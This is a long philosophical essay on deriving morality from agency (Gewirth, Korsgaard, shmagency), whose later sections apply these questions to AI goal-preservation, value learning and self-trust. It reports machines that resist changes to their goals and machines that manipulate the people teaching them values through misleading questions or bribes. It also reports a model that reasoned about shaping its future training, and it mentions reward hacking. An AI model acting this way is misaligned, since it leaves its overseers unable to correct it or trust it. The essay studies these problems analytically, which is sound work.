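In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents or contradict himself. He used "freedom" to mean control over one's own behaviour, and "well-being" to mean the other things people need to act successfully, such as life and health. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains that he chose these two because agents generally need them whatever their goals.

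Gewirth's argument traces what an agent has to think, given that he is acting. Caligula's version would go like this:

1. I am torturing this senator for a purpose, which is to make him suffer.
2. My purpose is good.
3. My freedom and well-being are good too, because I need them to achieve this purpose or any other.
4. I must have freedom and well-being.
5. I have a right to them, so other people ought not to take them away.
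6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
7. All agents with purposes have the same right.
8. I ought to respect the freedom and well-being of everyone my actions affect, as well as my own.

In a summary that Stuart Toddington quotes, Gewirth says that agents make these judgments "implicitly", so Caligula doesn't have to say any of this aloud. Caligula also doesn't have to think that torture is morally good. Gewirth writes in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* that an agent regards his purposes as good by whatever criteria they involve, and these need not be moral.

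The sixth step prevents Caligula from making an exception of himself. If he said that he has the right only because he is emperor, he would have to accept that he would lose it if he lost the throne. But as an ordinary citizen he would still have purposes and need freedom to pursue them, so the first five steps would still apply to him. Lecture notes from Pomona College (2019) make the same point about someone who claims the right only because he is an American or a man.

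If every step is sound, Caligula can't torture the senator without denying something he has to believe.

### Does needing something give anyone a right to it?

The fifth step is the hardest to accept. Gewirth defends it by supposing that Caligula denies having the right. He then has to admit that other people may take away his freedom and well-being, which means it is permissible for him not to have them. But he has already said he must have them. The Pomona notes treat this as a contradiction and conclude that he can't deny having the right.

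The contradiction disappears if "must" and "may" concern different things. A chess player who says she must keep her queen means she will lose without it. She can also say that her opponent may take it. In the same way, Caligula can need his freedom, protect it with guards, and still think the men plotting to kill him are doing nothing wrong.

Gewirth replies that the right in the fifth step is only "prudential", a claim that Caligula makes on other people to serve his own purposes. It becomes a moral right later, when he has to admit that his reason for claiming it applies equally to everyone else.

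This makes the fifth step easier to accept but the last one harder. If the right means only that other people ought to leave Caligula alone given what he wants, then the senator's right means only that Caligula ought to leave him alone given what the senator wants. Caligula can agree with that, because he doesn't care what the senator wants. The conclusion gives him a reason to stop only if the right binds people whatever their purposes are, and his need for freedom doesn't show that he has a right of that kind.

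Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, uses prudence to defend the view that Caligula should claim what agents in general need, and not just what he needs for torturing people. Bauhn argues that a prudent agent has to identify with the role of a "generic agent", which gives him reason both to claim the rights and to recognise that all agents have them. The first half is plausible, because Caligula may tire of torture and will need his health whatever he takes up next. But he could plan for all the purposes he might ever have and still take no interest in other people's, just as a man can insure himself against every possible illness without thinking that he should pay for anyone else's treatment.

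The legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld believes that Gewirth's argument works, but he acknowledges that many people are sceptical, so he offers a second argument that starts from the acceptance of human rights. This argument may be useful against a government that has signed a human rights treaty and then violates it, but it has no force against Caligula, who has never accepted that anyone has human rights.

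### What action aims at

Constitutivists start from what it is to act, rather than from what agents need, as Gewirth does. They think some norms bind every agent because following them, or aiming to, is part of being an agent. Luca Ferrero's entry on the subject in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) illustrates this with chess. Someone who moves a rook into danger is playing chess badly, but someone who moves it diagonally isn't playing chess at all. If morality were related to action as the rules are to chess, nobody could reject it and go on acting.

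Even the view's best-known critic, David Enoch, calls it "a natural and attractive thought" in *Constitutivism*, a chapter on one of its recent versions. It is attractive partly because it could explain why people ought to be moral without assuming that moral facts exist independently of anyone's point of view.

The most ambitious version is Christine Korsgaard's. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she distinguishes actions, which come from the person as a whole, from things like twitches, which merely happen to a person. But people aren't whole to begin with, because they have conflicting desires and, unlike other animals, can't rely on instinct to settle which ones to act on. They have to choose principles that determine which desires give them reasons. By acting on such principles, a person makes herself into a single agent, and Korsgaard thinks this is the basic function of action.

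To reach morality, Korsgaard next claims that genuine reasons must be public. A principle can provide reasons only if every rational agent could accept it, so anyone who acts has to choose principles that she could will as laws for everybody. This is Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, and Korsgaard derives morality from it much as Kant did. On her view, when Caligula tortures the senator, he fails at something he attempts whenever he acts.

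The claim about public reasons is the weak point. Caligula may well need a principle to be a unified agent, but "cause as much suffering as possible" is a principle, and a man with only one aim seems unusually unified. It isn't clear why he would be less unified just because his victims couldn't accept his principle.

David Velleman, in *How We Get Along* (2009), claims less. He thinks action aims at intelligibility, so that agents always try, among other things, to do what makes sense to them. If the bottle collector finds herself in front of her cupboard with no idea why she went there, she will probably stop until she remembers. For Velleman, the more an action helps the agent understand what she is doing, the better it is as an action. He thinks this aim encourages people to develop a moral way of life, but he doesn't try to derive morality from it.

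This may be true of most people, who have to live with others and explain themselves to them, but it is less likely to be true of Caligula. He knows exactly why he tortures people, and he would probably be puzzled by his own behavior if he spared the senator.

Both versions have to explain how anyone can act badly. If acting on public reasons is part of what action is, then Caligula's torture seems not to be an action at all, and so not a bad one. Constitutivists reply that an agent can have an aim without achieving it, as when a chess player tries to checkmate an opponent and fails. But this reply means that a critic has to show both that Caligula has the aim and that his conduct falls short of the standard.

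### Why not be a shmagent?

Enoch (2006) objects that even if agents must aim at self-constitution or intelligibility, as constitutivists claim, someone can still ask why he should be an agent. A chess player who has found the best move on the board should still leave if the building is about to collapse. The aim of chess gives her a reason to make the move only if she has a reason to be playing. Enoch thinks the aims of agency likewise give someone reasons only if he has a reason to be an agent.

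Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but lacks the aim that explains the norms of agency. When Korsgaard tells the shmagent that he can't be an agent without aiming to constitute himself, he answers, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". He needs a reason to be an agent, and those norms can't be that reason because they apply only to agents.

In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, it covers everything else that people do intentionally, including taking up chess and giving it up. Second, people have to exercise agency even to decide whether to be agents, because weighing reasons is part of what agents do, whereas a chess player can stop playing while she decides whether to continue. Even someone contemplating suicide is looking for a good enough reason, and if she found one, acting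 on it would also require agency.

A shmagent who asks for reasons and listens to the answers is therefore already an agent. His challenge defeats itself because he can't make it without doing what he says he doesn't care about. This is a different kind of self-defeat from that of the collector, whose aim leaves her with fewer bottles.

Enoch answered in 2011 that the shmagent was never meant to be a real opponent. He compared the shmagent to a philosopher who argues in a paper that writing papers, instead of books, corrupts the mind. The philosopher is a hypocrite, but she may be right, and people who write papers still have to answer her. Similarly, showing that the shmagent is a hypocrite doesn't show that anyone should be an agent.

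Enoch adds that the fact that you can't help doing something is no better an argument that you should do it than the fact that you do it. The philosopher Hille Paakkunainen illustrates Enoch's point with an invented game of stealing food from children. If you couldn't stop playing, that wouldn't give you a reason to steal the food.

*New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler 2019) explains that Ferrero responds by distinguishing two ways of asking the question. Someone outside agency might ask whether to become an agent, or an agent might ask whether to remain one. Ferrero claims to have ruled out only the first. He accepts that constitutivists may have to answer the second, and he says in his encyclopedia entry that they have yet to explain convincingly how facts about what agents can't avoid become facts about what they should do.

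That concession limits the case against Caligula. If he asks why he should stop, the critic can point out that he is asking for a reason and so must care about reasons of some kind, but it doesn't follow that the senator's pain is one of them.

### Leaving the office

Other constitutivists have tried to do without the claim that agency is inescapable. Silverstein (2015) points out in *The Shmagency Question* that agency is easy to escape, since people do it whenever they fall asleep. Leaving it intentionally requires one last action, but that doesn't make it inescapable. Silverstein also has to do something in his office, such as standing up, before he can leave it, and he isn't trapped there.

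Silverstein thinks that the norms of agency survive because only agents can have reasons for action. An agent who asks whether to go on being one is often asking an ordinary question, such as whether to take a nap or throw herself on a grenade to save her comrades. She can use the norms of agency to answer such questions, and it doesn't undermine them if the answer is sometimes that she should stop being an agent. A shmagent doesn't perform actions, so he can't ask for reasons to perform them.

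Paakkunainen thinks both sides have worried too much about whether anyone has a reason to be an agent. If such a reason doesn't come from the nature of agency, constitutivists can't use it to explain where all reasons come from. If it does, they must already have explained how agency gives people reasons. She concludes that agents could have reasons to do all sorts of things without having a reason to be agents, much as a resident may owe taxes to a city she has no reason to live in.

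This is a good reply to the demand for a reason to be an agent. But as Paakkunainen recognises, constitutivists still have to show that the standards for acting well give people reasons. The food-stealing game shows that not all standards do.

Leffler accepts that human agents can't consistently ask the shmagent's question, but he argues that other beings could. He describes intelligent, well-informed Martians whose beliefs and desires explain everything they do. Nothing like Kant's categorical imperative plays any part in their psychology. A Martian notices facts that seem to count for or against its options, weighs them, and does what it most favors. By Korsgaard's definition it isn't an agent, so it can't have reasons. Yet it appears to have them, and it can sensibly wonder whether to become an agent.

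Korsgaard could say that the Martians have reasons of another sort, or that the Martians are irrelevant to human beings, who can't become Martians. Leffler answers that a theory of reasons should explain all reasons, and that the Martians' reasons look just like ours. Whether or not this refutes constitutivism as a general theory, it creates a problem for a critic of Caligula, who may be a Martian. If Caligula says that his beliefs and desires explain everything he does, the critic has to find the categorical imperative in his psychology, and his behaviour doesn't suggest that it is there.

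### Thin and rich ideas of agency

Evan Tiffany thinks that constitutivists use the word "agent" in two senses. Their claim that nobody can escape being an agent relies on a thin sense, perhaps just the ability to act for reasons, but they derive norms from a much richer one. Tiffany argues that they must use the same sense for both purposes, and that any sense thin enough to make agency inescapable won't support substantial norms.

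Leffler objects that this assumes what Tiffany needs to prove. Korsgaard doesn't believe in a thin kind of agency with a richer kind on top. She thinks that anyone who acts at all has taken on the whole of it. But Tiffany's complaint seems right as a description of what a critic can hope to achieve, since each addition to the idea of agency makes it easier for someone to say that he isn't that kind of agent:

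| What an agent has to do | Who might decline | What this would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Act for some reason | Nobody who asks for a reason | Hardly any aim |
| Take the means that it believes are necessary | Very few beings that get anything done | Singing on the windowsill of a burning hotel while intending to live |
| Try to make sense to itself (Velleman) | Someone who doesn't care why he does things | Acts that the agent finds baffling, but not Caligula's |
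| Act only on principles that every rational agent could accept (Korsgaard) | Martians, and perhaps Caligula | Torturing the senator |

Leffler (2024) argues in *Rationality, Shmationality* that constitutivists can't explain the authority of even the norm in the second row, because there could be beings very like agents whose minds don't depend on that norm.

It is hard to imagine an agent functioning unless it usually took the means to its ends, but it might do so without being committed to any rule. In *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes conforming to a norm from adhering to it. A driverless car can stop at every red light without adhering to the rules of the road as a competent driver does. A constitutivist needs to show that every agent adheres to certain norms, and showing that agents conform to them is not enough.

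One way to make a rich idea of agency harder to reject is to show how much a person would lose by rejecting it. Michael Bratman argues that the same capacity for planning allows people to carry out long projects, govern their own lives and act together. He doesn't say that planning is the only kind of agency, and he thinks its norms have authority only for those who have a reason to govern themselves. But someone who rejected those norms would have to give up nearly everything that people do over time or together. Most people would be unwilling to lose that much. Caligula would be unwilling too, since he needs plans and guards, but he can accept the norms of planning and still torture senators.

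Others defend the norms of agency by arguing that being the right kind of agent is valuable. According to Leffler, this argument doesn't determine which norms agents should follow. It also gives up what made constitutivism attractive to a critic, because Caligula would first have to agree about what is valuable.

Ferrero's entry describes a compromise on which the norms come from the kind of agency that humans have, with their biology, psychology and social life. These features vary less than individual desires do, and nobody can simply decide to be without them. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) goes further and argues that constitutivism is Aristotle's ethics in new terms, since it judges an agent by the standard of its kind. This makes it easier to say that something has gone wrong with Caligula. But he can ask why he should care about being a good specimen of his kind, just as the shmagent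 asked why he should care about being an agent. The paper maintains that an Aristotelian can give the same answer as a constitutivist, but this helps only if that answer works.

### Artificial agents

The compromise offers little guidance about agents that aren't human. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), by Chai and Railton, distinguishes several kinds and levels of agency in people and machines. A standard that applies at one level may not apply at another. For example, an AI system could plan well without having conflicting desires to unify, and so might not face the problem that Korsgaard thinks morality solves.

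*Against Coercion* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that treating advanced AI systems as agents could work better than controlling them as tools, and that people and digital agents would probably have a lot in common simply as agents. It says this requires that the systems be free to exercise the capacities agency depends on, and that people accept them as agents. It observes that AI systems have already learned to reason about the relevant concepts and apply them to themselves.

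However, an agent can reason about a value without holding it. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a machine might be excellent at working out what it morally ought to do, and even at writing ethics papers, while caring only about paperclips. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being at all motivated to do it. Dung replies that, if they are right, a machine that said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips would not have made a sincere moral judgment, but its victims would still be dead. Similarly, if Korsgaard's definition of agency is correct, the machine may be only a shmagent, but it will behave in the same way.

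Dung argues that ruling out such a machine would require showing that it couldn't acquire certain problem-solving abilities without having certain final aims. That would be a discovery about how minds work, which a definition of "agent" can't replace. Dung thinks current research gives some reason to expect the opposite, because developers can train systems to maximise almost any reward very well, including pointless ones. In some video games, systems have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing as the designers intended. He says it is still an open question whether training on such a wide range of rewards could also produce a machine able to solve many complex problems in the real world.

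## Do an agent's own aims tell it to keep or change them?

An agent that can't find a standard outside its aims can still use those aims to decide whether to keep or change them. Suppose a hypnotist offers to stop the collector caring about bottles. She knows that her love of bottles causes them to break, so it seems to give her a reason to accept. But it also seems to give her a reason to refuse, because nobody would look after the bottles if she stopped caring. Philosophers have mostly discussed cases where an agent's aims give it a reason to change them, while writers on AI have mostly discussed cases where they give it a reason to keep them.

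### Reasons to give up an aim

Parfit describes a man facing an armed robber who has no better choice than to make himself irrational. The police are fifteen minutes away, and the robber threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he hands over the gold in the safe. If the man hands it over, the robber will probably kill the whole family anyway, because they could report his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill one child to prove that he is serious. So the man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. He says that he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only run away.

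The man's love for his children gave him a reason to become, for a while, someone who doesn't act on that love. His old aims return when the drug soon wears off, but some changes would have to last. Parfit imagines that lie detectors become so good that nobody can deceive anyone. People then refuse to make agreements with anyone who would break a promise whenever doing so was to their advantage. A self-interested woman would be better off if she became trustworthy. Suppose she can do this only by coming to believe that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for her. According to the Self-interest Theory, this belief is false, but she should make herself hold it. She could pay a hypnotist to give her the belief and make her forget the visit, since she couldn't keep the belief if she remembered why she had acquired it.

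If everyone had reasons like hers to reject the whole theory, it would be self-effacing, meaning that it would require its believers to stop believing it. Parfit denies that this would make it self-defeating, because the theory gives people the aim of making their lives go well, and believing the theory isn't part of that aim. People who followed it by ceasing to believe it would have better lives as a result.

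The theory that led the woman to adopt her new belief doesn't support that belief. If the Self-interest Theory is true, her new belief is false, and if the theory is false, the fact that it implies she should hold the belief is no evidence that the belief is true. Something similar holds for aims. The collector might have a reason to take up stamps if they would keep her away from the shelves, but this wouldn't show that stamps are worth collecting.

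### Reasons to protect an aim

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and, later, Bostrom argued that agents will usually try to keep their final aims. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the argument, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it ensures that its future versions pursue it too. This is why Gandhi, in the thought experiment, refuses the pill that would make him want to kill.

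Parfit's cases and this argument use the same rule. Both judge every option, including a change of aims, by the aims that the agent has now. The rule gives different advice because the facts differ. The collector has 300 bottles, buys 30 a year and breaks 40:

| What happens | Intact bottles after ten years |
|---|---|
| She goes on caring, with open shelves | 200 |
| She stops caring and leaves the bottles locked up | 300 |
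| She stops caring and sells them | 0 |
| She goes on caring, but a padded rack halves the breakages | 400 |

If the rack works, she should keep her love of bottles. If it doesn't, she should see the hypnotist, but only after making sure she won't then sell the collection, perhaps by putting it in a trust. So her aim gives her a reason to give it up only if having it does more harm than her efforts do good, and if the bottles will be safe once she has lost interest. It gives her a reason to keep it if she will achieve more by continuing to work for it. Reasons to keep an aim are probably more common, since most aims need someone to pursue them. But Bostrom himself allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it.

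The Russian nobleman, who is left-wing at twenty and right-wing at sixty, would have a reason at twenty to fix his politics for life if he could. This would also end his self-defeat, because his older self would no longer cancel his gifts. But at sixty he would have just as good a reason to wish he had always been right-wing. Omohundro's argument supports keeping whichever aims the agent has when it gets the chance to protect them.

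### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its aims. They call instrumental rationality "means-rationality" and distinguish it from "ends-rationality", which is choosing one's aims for good reasons. Bostrom's argument is about means-rationality, and he can't easily appeal to ends-rationality because he wants to cover agents with almost any aim, however pointless.

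One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines cake from a friend. She isn't failing to take the means to her goal on Tuesday, because she no longer has it. On Monday she still had the goal, but she hadn't yet failed to achieve it. Southan and colleagues conclude that an agent who abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. They claim only that an intelligent machine that gave up its goals would not be making an instrumental mistake. They don't predict that such machines will do this, or deny that keeping a goal usually helps an agent to achieve it.

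This resembles the case of the man who sits singing in the burning hotel. On a common reading of what coherence requires, he could become coherent by no longer intending to live. If dropping an end is always an acceptable way to meet the requirement, it is hard to see how the requirement could forbid dropping one.

Critics of the paper answered that Ronya makes her mistake on Monday. One of them gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall, and pressing the button is necessary to get one. According to the critic, instrumental irrationality is failing to take the necessary means to one's goal, so it doesn't matter that she won't mind the unfinished wall later.

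The paper anticipates this objection. It accepts that an agent normally shouldn't deprive itself now of something it will need later, but makes an exception when that thing is the goal itself. If Marian threw away her only paintbrush on the first day, she would fail on the second day at something she still wanted to do. Giving up the goal would not lead to such a failure, because she would no longer have that goal.

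The exception is hard to justify if Marian cares about the wall. On the first day she wants the wall to be blue, and it will be just as unpainted whether she loses the brush or the goal. If she only wanted to avoid having an unachieved goal, she would have no reason to object to losing the goal, but that is a different and odd aim. Another critic complained that the paper separates having a goal from wanting anything. An employee who tells her boss that finishing a report is her goal, but doesn't care whether it gets finished, hardly has that goal.

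The disagreement becomes clearer if we ask which values an agent uses to assess its future. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> be the state of the world on two successive days, let *V*<sub>0</sub> be the agent's present values, and let *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub> be the values it will have on those days. It could try to maximise either of these totals:

*V*<sub>0</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + *V*<sub>0</sub>(*s*<sub>2</sub>)

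*V*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + *V*<sub>2</sub>(*s*<sub>2</sub>)

Suppose a machine wants paperclips and can make ten paperclips or ten cakes a day. It could also come to want specks of dust, and a million of those already exist.

| Plan | Total by its present values | Total by its values at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips on both days | 20 | 20 |
| Make paperclips, then want and make cakes | 10 | 20 |
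| Make paperclips, then want dust | 10 | 1,000,010 |

A machine that values paperclips and judges the future by its present values will try to keep valuing them. If it instead judges the future by the values it will have then, it will be indifferent to switching to cakes and will strongly favor switching to dust. One critic therefore thought the paper must be assuming agents who don't look ahead, or who judge the future by their future values. One of the three philosophers replied that the paper assumes neither, because its claim is that abandoning a goal leaves nothing unsatisfied, not that it satisfies the agent more.

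That reply doesn't explain how a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible over both days could rationally choose ten over twenty. If it assesses the future by its present values, changing its goal is the worse option. The timing argument seems right about aims that depend on the agent continuing to have them. Someone who plans to swim tomorrow, but only if she still feels like it, has no reason to make sure she still feels like it. But a father who wants his children to be safe usually wants them to be safe even if he stops loving them, so he has a reason to keep loving them.

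So whether an agent has a reason to protect its aim depends on what the aim is. This weakens Bostrom's argument somewhat, because instrumental convergence is supposed to apply to minds quite unlike ours, and we can't assume they will care about the future as that father does. In the discussion of the paper, the same philosopher agreed that AI systems might well have aims like the father's and would then have a reason to preserve them.

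### An apple worth $1 and $2

An agent can use its present aims to judge a proposed change to them only if they favor either accepting or rejecting it. In *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less*, Katja Grace asks what happens if the aims conflict. Money pumps are supposed to give such an agent a reason to become consistent, because it is losing money for nothing, but Grace doubts that the agent has to see it that way.

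Suppose a woman regards an apple as worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. She is willing to buy or sell at either price, and thinks each trade leaves her no better or worse off. She ends up a dollar richer if she buys an apple for $1 and sells it for $2, and a dollar poorer if she buys it for $2 and sells it for $1. Since she was indifferent to every step, she seems to be indifferent between having a dollar more and having a dollar less. By repeating the trades, she can show the same for any amount of money.

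She can reach any combination of apples and dollars this way. To gain *a* apples and *d* dollars, she buys 2*a* + *d* apples at $1 each and sells *a* + *d* at $2 each, where a negative number means the opposite trade at the same price. For example, to go from four apples to two with no change in her money, she sells four at $1 each and spends the $4 on two at $2 each. So she is implicitly indifferent between four apples and two. The problem extends to other goods, since a loaf of bread worth $2 to her is worth both one apple and two.

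The critic points out that an agent with incoherent preferences could lose a dollar for nothing. But the agent itself judges having lost the dollar to be exactly as good as still having it. Grace accepts that such an agent could judge it better to become more coherent, but says it could equally judge it better to become less coherent. She compares this to logic, where every statement follows from a contradiction.

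Grace's argument has a gap, because it assumes that the woman's indifference carries over from one trade to the next. That is a requirement of consistency, which an agent with inconsistent preferences may not satisfy. When the woman compares $2 with $1 directly, she may prefer $2, which gives her a reason to avoid trades that cost her a dollar. But she also judged each of those trades fair, and Grace can ask why her preference for more money should overrule that judgment.

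*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues that an agent's own preferences can give it a reason to change its overall pattern of choices. In the paper's example, Assistant-Bot buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something no better than it had for $5. These choices could be consistent, for instance if the bot just likes agreeing to things. But if it really wants its user to have money and a good membership, and gives these different weights in different comparisons, then its preference for money over nothing gives it a reason to change the pattern.

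This works if the bot's preference between overall results is more settled than its preferences about each deal. The bot is then mostly coherent and can use the coherent part to correct the rest. The argument doesn't help an agent whose preferences are equally unsettled at every level. Grace says in a note that it isn't clear to her that a genuinely incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform, though she guesses that in practice such creatures often do.

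Real agents may also stop an inconsistency in some of their preferences from spreading to the rest. A reader of Grace's post about apples suggested that people do this with things they regard as sacred, by refusing to trade them for ordinary goods or by trading in only one direction. A mother might have inconsistent views about how much to spend on her son's health. But if she would never accept money to make him less healthy, nobody can lead her through a circle of trades, and she can still prefer $2 to $1.

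Even an agent with a reason to become consistent may have no reason to do so in any particular way. Grace expects agents to end up near where they started, so someone who was indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one might settle on twelve. The woman might similarly settle on $1.50 for an apple. That would stop her losses, but so would $1 or $2, and none of her original preferences favors $1.50.

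Grace also mentions pressures from outside the agent: designers may want to make it more coherent, and coherent agents may have an advantage in competition. *Agency and Coherence* adds that an incoherent agent on its own falls only into traps that turn up by chance, whereas coherent agents will deliberately exploit it. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made people coherent, so these pressures can't be overwhelming. They may help predict which agents will be common, but they don't answer her question about what an incoherent agent has reason to do. Assistant-Bot's user, however, has an obvious reason to fix the bot, because he is paying for the gym.

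### Agents that learn what to value

Some agents are supposed to change their values. Programmers may not be able to specify in advance everything they want a machine to care about, so they might let it learn by asking them questions. But the machine already has some values when it asks, and these may give it a reason to influence the answer. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that it could question people when they are tired, phrase its questions misleadingly, or offer bribes.

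His main example, based on a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, is a machine that is unsure whether it should value baking cakes or killing people, and considers the two equally likely. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which value is right before it acts. A cake is worth 1 if it should value baking cakes, and a death is worth 1 if it should value killing people.

If the machine doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at half of 3, or 1.5. What it expects from asking depends on how it judges its later acts:

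| How it judges what it will do after asking | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| By its present, divided values | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the answer, which it can't predict | 2 | 1.5 |
| By the answer, which it knows will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

A machine that judges by its present values won't ask, because it might be told to bake a cake, and it now values one cake at only 0.5. This is Omohundro's argument applied to an agent that is uncertain about its values. Having the machine judge by the values the answer gives it solves the problem, as long as it has no idea what the answer will be. But if it has worked out that the answer will be "cake", it again prefers not to ask, because it would rather stay unsure and cause three deaths than become sure and bake one cake. If cakes were easier to produce, it would be as keen to ask as it was to avoid asking, and would give up something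 to get the answer.

Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the machine does, the probability it expects to give each set of values afterwards must equal the probability it gives that set now. A machine that knows it will be told "cake" must therefore value cakes already, and it gains nothing by avoiding the conversation. The rule resembles the familiar one that someone who knows what she will believe after seeing the evidence should believe it now.

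The rule needs strengthening. Suppose the machine can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. Someone reliable is about to tell it that the harder option is the right one. If it listens, it will make one of the right thing, worth 1. If it doesn't, it will make three of the easier thing, with an expected value of 1.5, so it would choose not to listen. Yet it hasn't broken the rule, because it still assigns equal probability to cakes and deaths being right, and expects to keep doing so on average. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any further fact, such as that cakes are easy to make.

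The safety lab Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, without any prompting, how its actions in training would affect future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

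Armstrong didn't know of any general agents that satisfied his rule, so he also described an "indifferent" agent. It pursues one set of values until an approved change and a different set afterwards, and it gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. He suggested it as a starting point for agents that actively want to learn. An indifferent collector would neither call the hypnotist nor turn him away, even if she knew his treatment would save her bottles.

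## How far can an agent check its own values from inside?

The collector can use her present aims to decide whether to see the hypnotist, but only if she understands them and reasons well about them. Before deciding, she may want to check that her reasoning is sound, that her aim still refers to something in the world, and that she would still want bottles if she knew more. She has to use the same mind that she is checking. Logicians have proved an exact limit on what a proof system can prove about its own reliability. No such theorem covers the other two checks, but both have other problems.

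### Why a proof system can't vouch for itself

Suppose the collector buys a machine, the Curator, that does something only after proving that no bottle will break as a result. Its proofs use a fixed set of axioms and rules, T, which is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The Curator then designs a faster replacement that would also act only on proofs in T. Before handing over, it has to prove that the replacement won't break anything, and it might reason like this:

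1. The replacement will do something only if it has proved in T that doing so is safe.
2. So T proves that everything the replacement does is safe.
3. Whatever T proves to be safe is safe.
4. So everything the replacement does is safe.

The Curator can establish the first two steps by inspecting the design. It can't establish the third, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. As Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019), whenever a system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. If □P means "P is provable", the theorem is

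□(□P → P) → □P

T can therefore prove "if T proves this act safe, then it is safe" only for acts it can already prove safe. If T could prove this about every act, it could prove that every act is safe, including pushing over the shelves.

*Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach, 2026) gives a short proof of a related result. If a system T proves its own soundness, meaning that whatever it proves is true, then T is inconsistent. The proof uses a sentence G that T proves is equivalent to "T does not prove G".

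1. Because of what G says, T proves that if G is provable, G is false.
2. Because T vouches for itself, it also proves that if G is provable, G is true.
3. G can't be both, so T proves that G is not provable.
4. That is just what G says, so T has now proved G.
5. T can check its own proofs, so it proves that G is provable, which contradicts step 3.

The Curator could avoid the problem by predicting everything its replacement will do and proving each act safe in advance, but if it could do that, it would hardly need a replacement. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the Vingean principle: an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Demski and Garrabrant compare the trust an agent needs to that of a driver who plans a route through a new city without planning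 every step. They add that an agent's future self also counts as a successor here. The Curator therefore has the same trouble proving that it is safe to leave itself switched on overnight.

Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about its own soundness. It does not show that T is unsound or that any value is wrong. A machine that wanted to smash every bottle would fail at the same step of the proof as a machine with the best possible values.

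### Trusting a successor anyway

The Curator could use a stronger system than its replacement. If it adds to T the axiom that T is sound, it gets a system, T+1, that can approve a replacement using T. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a principle of this kind, in which an extra assumption allows an outer proof system to trust an inner one. The inner system can't use that assumption again to trust a third. A Curator that starts with T+10 can therefore approve a line of ten replacements, each using a weaker system than the last, and the tenth can't approve another. The later machines also can't prove some things that the earlier ones could, even though they are meant to be improvements.

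The 2013 paper *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests letting the replacement look for proofs but not act. The Curator would check the proofs and move the bottles. This is safe but gives up much of the benefit of a faster machine. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes requiring a system to supply a proof with each change it makes to itself, so that people can still prove things about the system as a whole. That could guarantee particular properties if somebody has stated them precisely and trusts whatever checks the proofs.

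The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the difficulty comes from a bad definition of trust. An agent might trust its successor's logic because of beliefs, held outside that logic, about how the logic's statements correspond to the world. One reader objected that the logic and these beliefs together form a larger system, and the same obstacle applies to that system. The reply was that the agent needs to trust only what its successor proves in the original logic. This seems right for a single handover. But to approve a replacement of its own, the successor will need the extra beliefs too, and the first agent will have to trust decisions based on them.

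An agent could also trust its future self without grounds. Demski and Garrabrant say such agents tend to be consistent but may put things off forever. If the Curator has to mend a shelf at some point, it can leave the job until tomorrow, trusting its future self to do it. If it does this every day, it never mends the shelf.

Real agents are unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs, as MIRI acknowledges, and agents that settle for high confidence have better prospects. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) models a reasoner's beliefs as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 80 cents means the reasoner is 80% confident. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast will make unlimited profits from these prices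 while risking only a limited amount. This test is weaker than the Dutch book test, which any reasoner can fail just because the bookmaker knows a logical fact that she doesn't.

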